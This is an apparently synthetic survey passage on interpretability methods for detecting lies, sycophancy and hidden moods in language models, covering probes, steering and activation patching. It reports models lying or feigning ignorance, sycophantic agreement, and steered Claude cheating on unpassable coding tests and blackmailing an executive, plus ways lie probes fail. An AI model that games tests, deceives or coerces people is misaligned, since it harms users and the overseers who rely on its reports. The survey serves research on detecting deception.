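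*Rift* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its probe, trained only on English lies, separated lies from honest answers perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Probes also transferred between model families and between two ways of getting a model to lie. But the models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and they were instructed to tell every lie, so the probes may have detected the instruction rather than the lying. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), which trained probes on each kind of deception and tested them on the other, also notes that a direction that can be used to detect deception may not work for controlling it.

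### The same denial, true and false

The part of Liars' Bench most relevant to the warm reply is a set of identical answers, each consisting only of the sentence "I do not know the answer." Llama gave this answer 78 times to questions it had been able to answer elsewhere and 112 times to questions it couldn't answer. Only the first 78 are lies, because Llama could have answered those questions.

Al Zami and colleagues looked for a direction that represents this knowledge. They used 60 questions that a large model can certainly answer and 60 about private, unrecorded details of real places, which nobody can answer. After each question, they wrote a denial into the model's reply, in two wordings, and recorded the activations. The knowledge direction is the difference between the mean activations for the answerable and unanswerable questions. Both sets have the same denials, so the subtraction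 cancels out the effect of their wording.

They compared the result with 1,000 random directions:

| Model | AUROC of the knowledge direction | Exceeded by 2.5% of random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The direction works on Llama and Mistral but barely works on Qwen. The Gemma figure is weak evidence because it includes only 34 lies, and those lies match the honest denials only in their opening sentence.

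The random directions do surprisingly well because of a weakness in the test. The lies and the honest denials follow different questions, so their activations differ in many ways unrelated to knowledge. Al Zami and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison holds the wording constant but not the question. Their training questions have the same problem, because a classifier using only the text could tell answerable from unanswerable ones 95% of the time. When they later wrote more closely matched pairs, the classifier's accuracy fell to 86%, and they obtained almost the same direction. A stricter test would ask a model the same question before and after it learned the answer.

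The same study shows how a more obvious approach fails. Al Zami and colleagues had the models play deceptive and honest roles and took the difference of means between the two groups. Some of the deceptive roles involved knowing an answer and claiming not to. On Llama, the direction computed from these roles and their honest counterparts flagged 88% of the false denials, but it also flagged 95% of the true ones and none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge. It was detecting denials, whether true or false, and on the identical sentences it did no better than the best random directions.

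The approach behind the knowledge direction worked better, and it is probably the right one for hidden anger too. The direction detects whether the model knows something, and if the model has just denied knowing it, the model is lying. A probe could likewise detect the Assistant's anger without having to detect concealment, because anger combined with a friendly reply is hidden anger. The deflection vectors come from examples of concealment, so they may have the same weakness as the role-play direction.

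### Characters who believe false things

A model continuing the story about Linda and David has to keep track of what Linda believes. Models also have to keep track of what authors believe, as *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) shows with a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabegas are sentient is that".

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for such beliefs in Mistral-7B. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. Zhu and colleagues followed each version with a statement about what the pitcher contains and trained probes to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor would believe it.

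Noor's belief is harder to predict than the truth. She accepts "almond milk" if she saw the swap and "oat milk" if she didn't, so a probe needs to use both the statement and whether the word "not" appears. It can predict the truth without using what Noor saw. Zhu and colleagues' results fit this difference. Linear probes could predict the truth from many attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. Most of these heads were useless for predicting Noor's belief, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers predicted it with more than 80% accuracy. A probe could predict both at once from some single heads.

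If a model represents the beliefs of many characters, a probe can easily find the wrong one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed this for a method called contrast-consistent search. The method tries to find a model's knowledge without any labels. It uses pairs of texts, such as a film review followed by "It is positive" (x⁺) and the same review followed by "It is negative" (x⁻), and trains a probe p to make this sum as small as possible:

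(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when the probe gives one of the two a much higher probability than the other. The hope was that few things in a model besides knowledge would meet both conditions.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the reviews can make both terms of the formula zero. For example, a probe could set p(x⁺) to 1 and p(x⁻) to 0 for reviews that mention a dog, and the reverse for reviews that don't. Both terms would be zero for every review, although the probe has learned nothing about whether the reviews are positive. The formula gives this probe the same score as one that detects the truth, so the outcome depends on which property is most prominent in the activations.

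In experiments on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, the most prominent property was often somebody's opinion. When the researchers randomly added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" to each review, the probes predicted Alice's opinion and did badly at predicting the review's actual sentiment. In a subtler version, the prompt contained examples in which Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the probes trained by contrast-consistent search then predicted her answer to a new question about a company, while the rest predicted the correct answer. The probes differed only in their random starting values.

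Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only have detected whether the word "positive" after "Alice thinks it is" matched the one at the end of the text, without finding a representation of Alice's opinion.

Later studies used labels to examine what happens to a model's representation of truth when the model plays a character. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical figures, including Darwin. For each figure, they collected two sets of false statements on the same topics: ones the figure would have accepted, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and ones the figure would have rejected. They scored both sets with a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements, using a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

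If the model came to represent Darwin's errors as true, their scores should move towards 1, but they hardly moved. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character raised them by 0.05 on average. A more thorough form of character training, which also has the model reflect on itself as the character, raised them by 0.124. For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues tested a model that narrow training had made broadly malicious, as in the insecure-code experiments. Its scores for false statements that deny or excuse historical atrocities rose by 0.28.

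The models' behaviour changed in a similar but not identical order. When the researchers presented a claim as the model's own and then objected that many experts disagreed, the fine-tuned models defended it 14% of the time, the character-trained ones 62% and the malicious one 56%.

Even shallow role-play left some trace of the character's beliefs in the activations. Under prompting and fine-tuning, truth scores held up better for falsehoods the character would have accepted than for those it would have rejected, and this was true of all 15 characters. But a truth probe mostly picks up what is true today. Sturgeon and colleagues add that their probe may respond to something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

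### When lie detectors meet fiction

When a model plays a flat-earther, it says something false that it would contradict if asked normally, but the character is sincere, so it isn't obvious whether a lie detector should flag the statement. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts such statements as lies, since a user who reads them is misinformed either way. Its dataset contains 8,916 answers from three models, half from the ordinary assistant and half from 15 characters who reject established facts, including an astrologer, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

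They first scored each answer after the system prompt that had produced it. Most of the eight existing probes they tried did well, but a probe could succeed just by recognising the character's prompt. So they also placed both answers after the character's prompt, which meant that the flat-earther now sometimes said that the Earth is round. In a third test, they set obedience against truth. The model had to put its answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two candidates were the correct "(13)" and the incorrect "[11]". The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B, where an AUROC of 1 means that the probe always ranks true answers as more truthful than false ones:

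| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive for honesty or deceit | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
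| Simple true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Simple statements, plus questions with an order to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe (first row) and one that Cooney and colleagues developed (third row) both drop below chance once the prompt no longer gives the answer away. The last column suggests this may be because a model trained to be honest is usually obedient when it tells the truth, so a probe trained on its replies can fail to distinguish honesty from obedience.

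The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data include cases in which the system prompt orders the model to answer falsely, so answering truthfully means disobeying. As expected, this probe passes the obedience test, which resembles its training data, but its good score on the characters is evidence that the confusion was part of the problem. The confusion can't be the whole problem, because on a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the obedience test and two similar ones almost perfectly and still scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

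The winning probe is less useful for finding out why a model said something false. It gives low scores to both a role-played flat-earther's sincere claim and a deliberate lie, because both contradict what the ordinary assistant would say. It can therefore separate true statements from false ones, but it can't distinguish lying from role-play. That would require a second probe to detect whether the speaker believes the statement, as Zhu and colleagues' probes did for Noor. Nobody appears to have combined the two on falsehoods that a model produces itself.

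### Agreeing with the user

A model can also agree with a user for different reasons. It may agree with "I believe 18 − 12 = 5" to please the user, and with "I believe 18 − 12 = 6" because the answer is correct. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) call these sycophantic agreement and genuine agreement. They used only questions that the model answers correctly when the user expresses no opinion, so a wrong answer can't come from ignorance.

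The researchers computed a difference-of-means direction for each of the two kinds of agreement at every layer of Qwen3-30B. In the early layers the two directions were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, and the model seemed to represent only whether it was agreeing. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. In the middle layers each direction identified its own kind of agreement with an AUROC above 0.97. The pattern was the same in several other models. Exaggerated praise of the user had a third direction, which differed from the other two throughout.

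The result is clear, but it doesn't quite show that the model represents two reasons for agreeing. The labels depend only on whether the user is right, so every sycophantic reply contains a false statement and every genuine one contains a true statement. A direction for truth would therefore separate them too. A model that agrees with everything a user says will also agree that 18 − 12 = 6, and this scheme would count its agreement as genuine. To detect the reason for agreeing, researchers would need true claims that the model accepts only because the user made them. These are hard to find, because researchers can't say the model ignored a fact unless it knows that fact.

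Vennemeyer and colleagues' best evidence that sycophancy is separate from genuine agreement is that adding the sycophantic direction made the model accept more false claims but hardly changed how it treated true ones. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found less separation. Its steering direction captured agreement in general, and how much agreement it removed depended on the content and the style of the prompt. The model's sycophancy also varied with style. It gave in to the user in 93% of cases when the user wrote casually, 5% when the wording was neutral and 2% when the user wrote as an expert.

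Even purely sycophantic agreement can have several motives. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) points out that of two models with the same sycophancy score, one may seek approval while the other avoids conflict. These motives are much more like moods than facts, and checking the models' answers against an answer key cannot tell them apart.

### Checking a fact and checking a feeling

Researchers who study false statements can look up the truth, and they can ask the model the same question when it has no reason to answer wrongly. Neither check involves activations, and Simhi and colleagues needed both to separate ignorance from error.

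These checks catch bad labels. When Kumar told a 4-billion-parameter model to lie about which mammal builds a lodge, it described the North American beaver, which is the correct answer. He discovered that many of his supposed lies were true because anyone who knows the answer can spot this kind of failure. In a dataset of hidden emotions, the reply doesn't reveal the failure, because Cameron is supposed to sound calm even if the model doesn't take him to be desperate at all.

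The factual checks have limits too. Farquhar and colleagues write that there is no well-defined procedure yet for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what people think it knows. Cooney and colleagues argue that the problem is circular, because proving that a model is lying requires showing that it believes something else, which already takes a kind of lie detection. A detector can therefore be tested only on lies that somebody can already expose in at least one situation. They also warn that a model told to play a role may come to believe what the role requires, in which case its false statements are no longer lies.

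A character's belief is easier to infer than a feeling, though it can't be looked up like a fact. What Noor thinks follows from what she saw. Feelings follow less strictly from events, so Cameron's scenario has to state what he feels.

The closest equivalent to a knowledge test would be to stop the story before Cameron's calm reply, ask the model several times how Cameron feels, and keep only the scenarios where it always gives the same answer. This would at least remove cases where the model's reading differs from the label, but it would not show that the model represents the feeling while writing the reply, since it may work out the answer only when asked.

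The test is even weaker for the Assistant, because no scenario specifies what the Assistant feels after an insult and post-training has shaped what the model says about it. Researchers could replace the Assistant with a shop clerk who has the same lines and ask about the clerk. But post-training may have changed how the model represents the Assistant without changing how it represents clerks, in which case the answer would not apply to the Assistant.

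## Changing the internal state to see whether it matters

A probe for the Assistant's frustration could pass every control and still detect something that has no effect on what the model writes. To find out whether a state matters, researchers have to change it and see whether the model behaves differently.

### Readable but unused

Each part of a transformer reads its input through a matrix of weights, which can map some directions to zero. Suppose the activations contain a number that rises with the anger in a conversation, and every later component multiplies that number by zero. A probe could read the number perfectly, but the model would write the same reply whatever its value. The number might be a by-product of another calculation or a trace of insulting words in the conversation.

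*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested whether BERT uses properties such as part of speech by removing them from its activations and measuring how its word predictions changed. A high probe score did not mean that BERT used the property. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino examined a sparse autoencoder feature in Qwen3.6-27B that distinguished things the model knows about from things it doesn't, with an AUROC of 0.814. But Vicentino concludes that steering with several such features induces hallucinations rather than matching the model's confidence to its knowledge.

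### Adding, removing and swapping

In steering, researchers add a direction w of length 1 to the activation vector h:

h′ = h + s · N · w

Here N is the average length of the activation vectors at that layer, and s is the strength. A strength of 0.05 means a push of 5% of that average length, and a negative strength pushes the other way. If the behaviour changes, the model can respond to the direction, but it may not have been using that direction before the push.

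Removing a direction tests whether the model was relying on it. Researchers subtract h's component along the direction, as Sofroniew and colleagues did to clean their emotion vectors. One subtraction is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the same property along another direction. In amnesic probing, researchers therefore train a classifier, remove the direction it found, and repeat until new classifiers do no better than guessing. Removing many directions may damage the model in general, so a fair test compares the result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

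When removing a property has no effect, the result is harder to interpret. The property may survive in a form that linear classifiers can't read, or the model may have backup components that take over when the usual ones stop working. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) mentions the latter possibility.

Swapping, usually called activation patching, inserts a value from a real run. Makelov and colleagues explain it with landmarks. Researchers run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activations of one component. Then they run it on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activations in place of the component's own. If the model now answers "Paris", the component probably helps to recall where a landmark is. Researchers can also swap only the part of the activations that lies along one direction v and leave the rest alone:

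h′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

Causal abstraction uses such swaps to test a claim about the model's algorithm. A researcher might propose that an insult determines the Assistant's mood, which determines how carefully it does the next task. This small causal model predicts what happens if the mood from one conversation replaces the mood in another. The researcher makes the corresponding swap in the network and counts how often the output matches the prediction. One popular method, distributed alignment search, finds the direction to swap by adjusting it through training until the swaps have the predicted effect.

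### What each account of the warm reply predicts

To apply these methods to the warm reply, researchers need some later behaviour that could depend on the Assistant's mood. The user might insult the Assistant, receive the warm reply, and then ask it to check a long table for errors. Suppose the Assistant misses more errors after an insult than after a thank-you. The accounts differ on what should happen when researchers remove a direction from the insult onwards:

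| What the model represents | After removing anger | After removing calm |
|---|---|---|
| The Assistant is frustrated and hides it | It misses fewer errors | Its politeness may slip, but the extra errors remain |
| The Assistant is calm | No more change than with a random direction | The reply becomes sharper |
| Nothing about the Assistant's mood | No more change than with a random direction | No more change than with a random direction |

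If the Assistant is sorry rather than calm, removing contrition should take away the apology, and removing anger should again do little.

Adding anger would be a poor test because it would probably make the Assistant snap at the user on all three accounts. Even a model that represents no mood may respond to an anger direction when someone activates it. A better test would be a swap, in which researchers could take activations from a conversation whose system prompt describes the Assistant as privately fed up and insert them into one whose prompt describes it as unbothered. If the extra errors then appear in the second conversation, the difference between the two runs affects later work. But the swap may also carry over the words "fed up", so this experiment needs the same controls as a probe.

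The table assumes that hidden frustration would affect something. If removing it didn't change the reply, how the model handles the next task, or its answer to "are you upset?", the model might still represent the frustration, but the frustration would matter little to anyone who uses the model.

### Steering Claude towards desperation

In the closest published experiments, Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with emotion vectors while it was under pressure. They used seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass. Claude could say so, or it could cheat, for example by writing the expected answers into its code. As they raised the strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. With the "calm" vector, the rate fell from about 65% to about 10%.

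In one of these tasks, Claude has to sum a list of numbers faster than Python's own function can. The test lists happen to consist of evenly spaced numbers, for which a formula gives the sum at once. A program can therefore pass by checking a few entries and applying the formula, though it will return wrong sums for other lists. Sofroniew and colleagues also steered an earlier version of the model in the blackmail test, where the possible victim is an executive. At a strength of 0.05, the results were:

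| Steering | Cheats on the list task | Blackmails the executive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 22% |
| Towards desperate | 100% | 72% |
| Away from calm | 100% | 66% |
| Away from desperate, or towards calm | 0% | 0% |

The transcripts differ more than the percentages do. With "desperate" added, Claude tried the built-in function, saw it fail, noticed the evenly spaced numbers and wrote the formula, in the tone of a competent programmer. Sofroniew and colleagues found no visible emotion in this transcript. With "calm" subtracted, Claude also cheated, but it wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and asked itself whether it was supposed to cheat. Such signs of emotion became more common as the steering got stronger.

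So two transcripts can be equally composed even when only one was produced in a state that changes the model's choices. A person reading that transcript can see the trick in the code but not the state that made it more likely. This is the best evidence so far that a state can affect choices without affecting tone, as hidden frustration would have to. It is not evidence of concealment, because the vector may affect which solution Claude tries next more than it affects word choice, in which case there was nothing to hold back.

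The direction of the push also matters. Subtracting "nervous" increased blackmail, and Claude then calmly justified it as an ethical choice. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced it. If any push of this size weakened the model's restraint, these changes would all have raised the rate.

In conversations, "loving" had a less dramatic effect. In one example, a user claims that their paintings predict disasters. Claude normally suggests that the user is noticing coincidences and proposes a dated, sealed painting as a test. It spoke of a gift and advised the user to paint joy and healing when "loving" was added, and became blunter when "loving" was subtracted. The warmth of a reply therefore depends on at least one internal direction that researchers can turn up or down. This is some evidence against the idea that courtesy is a reflex that involves no mood. But these experiments did not remove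 "loving" or "calm" from the reply to an insult, so they don't show what that reply depends on.

### An imposed state and a natural one

Steering produced the desperation in these experiments, so it may differ from what happens when Claude runs out of options without steering. Sofroniew and colleagues have some evidence that the two are related. They ran six versions of the blackmail prompt 50 times each without steering, and the versions that produced more blackmail tended to have higher "desperate" scores and lower "calm" scores before Claude began writing. In an unsteered run of the list task, the "desperate" score rose as the tests failed, stayed high while Claude considered the trick, and fell when the trick worked.

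In their experiment on preferences, the researchers made a similar comparison for many emotions at once. Claude chose between pairs of 64 activities, from formatting tables to helping someone defraud the elderly, and the researchers converted the choices into ratings like those used in chess. They then steered with emotion vectors on the words that named half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated closely with how well the emotion's natural score had predicted Claude's preferences (r = 0.85). This agreement suggests that the effects of steering are related to the vectors' natural role.

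Still, steering applies the same push throughout, while the natural scores rise and fall with the text. Steering can also change which character the model is speaking as. When Sofroniew and colleagues added a version of the "desperate" vector after the greeting "Hi, Claude", the model wrote the lines of a parent begging to get to a sick son's school, so the desperation was the parent's rather than the Assistant's. Someone who steers towards frustration and gets an angry reply should check whether the Assistant is still the one speaking.

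Subtraction has a related problem, because a fixed push can carry the activations past zero to unusually low values. In the table, pushing away from "desperate" reduced cheating from 30% to 0%, which suggests that desperation was partly responsible for the unsteered cheating. Projecting "desperate" out of the unsteered runs would be a cleaner test, because it would remove only the component that was there.

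Interventions often put a model into internal states far from any that occur naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examined three popular methods: patching along a mean difference, editing through a sparse autoencoder, and distributed alignment search. All three moved the activations away from their natural distribution, even where the resulting behaviour looked right.

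Models also sometimes resist steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off their task. In 3.8% of cases, Llama 3.3 70B interrupted itself with remarks like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering was still on. Smaller models did this less often. A steered model's output can therefore reflect both the steering and the model's correction of it.

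### The same working with three different origins

Researchers can also trace how an answer arises in an ordinary run. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) does this for three cases where Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out similar steps for different reasons. It diagrams which internal features led to which others and, eventually, to the written words.

In the first case, the model had to multiply the square root of 0.64 by 5 and round down. It wrote that the root is 0.8, and the diagram showed that it had calculated this. In the second, it had to do the same with the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate on its own. It wrote down a value anyway, and the diagram showed no sign that it had calculated one. In the third, the user mentioned getting an answer of 4 by hand, and the model then gave the cosine as 0.8. According to the diagram, it had worked backward from the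 user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get that value.

The first and third answers contain almost the same line, in which 0.8 times 5 is 4, but the 0.8 came from a different place in each. Changing the text would also help tell these two apart, since a tester could replace the user's 4 with a 3 and see whether the cosine changes to match. For the warm reply, no equally simple edit would distinguish calm from concealed frustration.

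The diagrams describe a more readable stand-in for part of the model, so they are hypotheses about the model itself. To test a diagram, researchers suppress one of its features in the model and see whether the features and words that should depend on it change.

### Deception features and claims of experience

Suppressing features can also change what a model says about itself. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt told models to focus on their own focusing and to keep feeding their output back into it. They then asked about any direct subjective experience. Most of the GPT, Claude and Gemini models they tested described one in every trial, and almost never did so after a control task such as writing about Roman history. (Claude 4 Opus was an exception and often claimed experience after the controls too.)

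Researchers tested whether Llama 3.3 70B's claims to be conscious were role-play by steering it with sparse autoencoder features related to deception and role-play. In each trial, they either suppressed or amplified two to four of these features together and asked the model whether it was conscious at that moment. It said yes in 96% of the trials with the features suppressed and 16% of those with them amplified.

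Berg and colleagues argue that if the claims were an act, amplifying these features should produce more of them. Amplifying the features produced fewer claims, so they suggest that the denials may be the act. They do not conclude that the model is conscious.

Another possible explanation is that developers train models to deny experience, and suppressing the features just weakens this training. Berg and colleagues reply that the same steering had little effect on violent, sexual and other content that training also discourages, and that it produced no claims of experience after the control tasks. The second reply is weaker than it looks because denials may be so firmly established after those tasks that this amount of steering can't shift them. Context also affects denial without any steering. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* found that models which had chosen to write about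 consciousness were less likely to deny experience later in the conversation.

Berg and colleagues themselves raise another possibility, that the model imitates the way people describe their experience without representing this as a performance. Deception and role-play features would then have nothing to detect. *Who Put the I in AI?* endorses this explanation. It also argues more generally that steering a self-report shows that the report depends on the representations that lead to it, but doesn't show that it depends on any state the report is about.

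The effect of suppressing a feature is also uncertain. The evidence that these features relate to honesty comes from questions that invite common misconceptions, on which the model scored 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. That comparison doesn't show whether suppression made the model more honest or amplification made it less so. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) steered the same Llama model with features related to antisocial traits, and found that negative steering made narcissism and harmful choices more common rather than less. Each condition had only five samples, but the result is a reason not to assume that suppressing deception features makes a model honest.

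No one seems to have published a direct replication of the steering result. The nearest study, *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience*, used different methods and found no sign that models lie when they deny sentience. A simple control would be to keep the self-referential prompt, suppress the same features, and ask whether the model has a body or ate breakfast. If it also answers yes to these questions, the steering has made it more likely to agree rather than more honest.

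Someone could try the same method on the warm reply by suppressing deception features after an insult and asking whether the Assistant is upset. A "yes" would raise the same doubts. It would be more convincing if it came mainly when the system prompt describes the Assistant as privately stung, and rarely when the prompt describes it as unbothered.

### Effects through an unused pathway

Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping can mislead when researchers swap only along one direction, because the patch may change the output through a pathway that the model wasn't using. This can happen even though the inserted values come from a real run, which makes swapping look safer than steering.

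Suppose the activations consist of two numbers, which are (2, 0) in a conversation with a frustrated Assistant and (0, 0) in one with a calm Assistant. No later layer uses the first number, while raising the second would make the reply curt. Swapping the whole frustrated state into the calm conversation doesn't change the reply, because the swap changes only the first number.

Now a researcher swaps only the component along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. This component is √2 in the frustrated state and 0 in the calm state, so the patched state is (0, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1). The second number is now 1, a value it had in neither conversation, and the reply becomes curt. This happens because v combines the first number, which differs between the conversations but has no effect on the reply, with the second, which affects the reply but was the same in both. The researcher could therefore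 wrongly conclude that v carries the Assistant's frustration.

Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in GPT-2 Small. In a typical test sentence, Mary and John go shopping together, and John then gives milk to someone whose name is left blank. The model fills in "Mary", partly by keeping track of which name came first. They used training to find a direction that seemed to carry the order of the names, but it was in a layer that, according to earlier work, contributes almost nothing to the task. They found the same effect in factual recall, which may explain why researchers can edit a fact in weights that don't seem to store it.

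They still accept some uses of patching. In the same task, they found a direction that does carry the order of the names and confirmed its role with further experiments. This direction is in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They consider the illusion less likely there.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues test a direction by dropping the part that the next layer ignores and patching along what remains. If most of the effect disappears, they suspect an illusion. Wu and colleagues apply this test to a toy network that Makelov and colleagues had designed. It copies its input x through three hidden units:

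output = 0 · x + 2 · 0 + 1 · x

The next layer ignores the first unit and the second is always 0, so the output depends only on the third. Everyone agrees that the third unit is the right one to patch. When the input is 1, patching in the third unit's value from a run with input 5 gives an output of 5. But when Wu and colleagues drop the part of the third unit's direction that the next layer ignores, the output is only 1.8. This removes four-fifths of the patch's effect, so the test wrongly rejects the third unit.

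Wu and colleagues add that activations normally vary along directions that later layers ignore, and that a good explanation can include such variation. They also question the evidence from GPT-2. The patches in the suspect layers produced the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that the search found no relevant structure.

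This reply to the test is sound, but it doesn't resolve the original worry. In the example with two numbers, neither conversation produced the patched state, and the curt response still comes from a number that was 0 in both.

Later work has shifted from the word "illusion" to how large an effect a patch should have. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare every learned patch with a swap of the whole state at the same place. This swap involves no training, so its effect comes from the network alone. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In the example, the patch along (1, 1)/√2 raises the second number by 1, a patch along (1, −1)/√2 lowers it by 1, and swapping the whole state has no effect.

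On CausalGym, a set of tests for methods that change internal states, swapping a direction learned by distributed alignment search typically scores two to three times as high as swapping the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the training, which rewards any direction for having a larger effect. In one test, Qwen2.5-0.5B reads a film review and chooses between "terrible" and "great". Swapping the learned direction just before the output moved the choice three times as far as swapping the whole state. When they trained the direction to match the whole state's effect instead, most of the excess disappeared, and they found the same across fourteen models. Learned directions also had effects at places inside the network where swapping the whole state had no significant effect.

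The emotion vectors avoid this particular problem because Sofroniew and colleagues computed them from average activations and did not select them for their influence on cheating or blackmail. An emotion vector could still affect the output through a normally inactive pathway, especially when steering pushes it beyond its natural range.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) describe a more basic difficulty in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If researchers allow arbitrarily complicated ways of reading a variable such as mood from the activations, then under reasonable assumptions they can match any network to any algorithm. Most studies instead assume that the variable lies along a direction or in a flat subspace. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), no causal variable in a pretrained language model is known to take a nonlinear form. This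 gives some support to that assumption, though Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that a lasting mood might be an exception. A researcher who looks for such a mood with a very flexible method could make a network without one appear to have it.

For the warm reply, it would be sensible to start by swapping the whole state, at the tokens of the insult and the reply, between a conversation with a frustrated Assistant and one with a calm Assistant. If the swap doesn't change later behaviour but changing one direction within that state does, researchers should be suspicious of the direction. If the swap does change later behaviour, they still have to find out which part of the state is responsible, because it also contains whatever the model has carried forward from the words of the system prompt.

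## Models trained to say the same thing for different reasons

Swapping internal states between conversations only helps if researchers know what the states were. A system prompt that describes the Assistant as privately fed up may not make the model represent the Assistant that way. Researchers have more control if they train two copies of a model to give the same reply for different reasons. They can then score a detector by how well it tells the copies apart.

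Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues did something similar in 2023 with measurement tampering. In their datasets, several measurements all indicate success, either because the outcome was good or because something interfered with them. This is the diamond-in-the-vault problem, except that the researchers know the true outcome and can check a detector's answers.

### Alice, who lies, and Bob, who doesn't know

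Marks and colleagues describe how a model could give the same denial either by lying or by switching characters. Suppose a model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developer trains it to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play an Alice who knows the results and pretends not to. Or it might play an honest Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the 2024 Olympics come up. In the second case no character lies, because Bob doesn't know who won, but the user is misled either way.

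Probes should give different results in the two cases, but the results depend on whose beliefs and knowledge a probe measures:

| What the probe detects | Alice knows and lies | The model switches to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that the speaker believes is false | Yes | No |
| A statement that the ordinary assistant believes is false | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge that the speaker has | Yes | No |
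| Knowledge that the model has | Yes | Probably |
| Which character is speaking | Alice | Bob |

von Klinski and colleagues define a lie by the ordinary assistant's beliefs, so they would count Bob's denial as one. A knowledge probe may also respond to Bob, because the model's weights contain the results whoever is speaking. The role-play experiments by Sturgeon and colleagues make this likely. Llama adopted a historical figure's identity in 100% of tests with a system prompt and 98.4% after fine-tuning, but its internal truth scores hardly moved.

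A probe that detects which character the model is playing would therefore be the most informative. Researchers could train it on questions that both characters can answer, such as who won a race in 2016, so that it can't succeed by recognising denials. They could also ask a follow-up question about 2022, which Alice could answer and Bob couldn't. But the model might switch back to Alice as soon as the topic changes, so the probe has to work while the model is writing the denial.

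No one appears to have trained this pair. Al Zami and colleagues, who cite the example, came closest, but they used system prompts instead of training. Their prompts assign roles such as a "feigned novice", who knows the answer but claims not to, and an "honest novice", who doesn't know it. The direction they computed from such roles mostly detected the wording of a denial.

They also tested their knowledge direction on a trained liar from Liars' Bench, a fine-tuned model that knows the user's gender but denies knowing it, using honest denials for comparison. On the Llama version, the direction had an AUROC of 0.861, slightly above 0.824, the 97.5th percentile for random directions. When the original Llama read the same transcripts, the AUROC was only 0.629, so most of the signal came from the fine-tuned model's state rather than from the text. But the lies and the honest denials concern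 different topics, which may explain the small margin over random directions. On the Mistral version, the direction did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.440.

### The same code with and without a request

The insecure-code experiments come closer to a trained pair, since training on the same insecure code made models malicious only if the users in the training data hadn't asked for insecure code. Inoculation prompting means requesting the bad behaviour during training and leaving the request out afterwards. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, while praise for real bullying teaches the child to bully.

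There is also an explanation that doesn't mention character. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures how much a request s accounts for a reply y:

A(y) = log P(y | s) − log P(y | no request)

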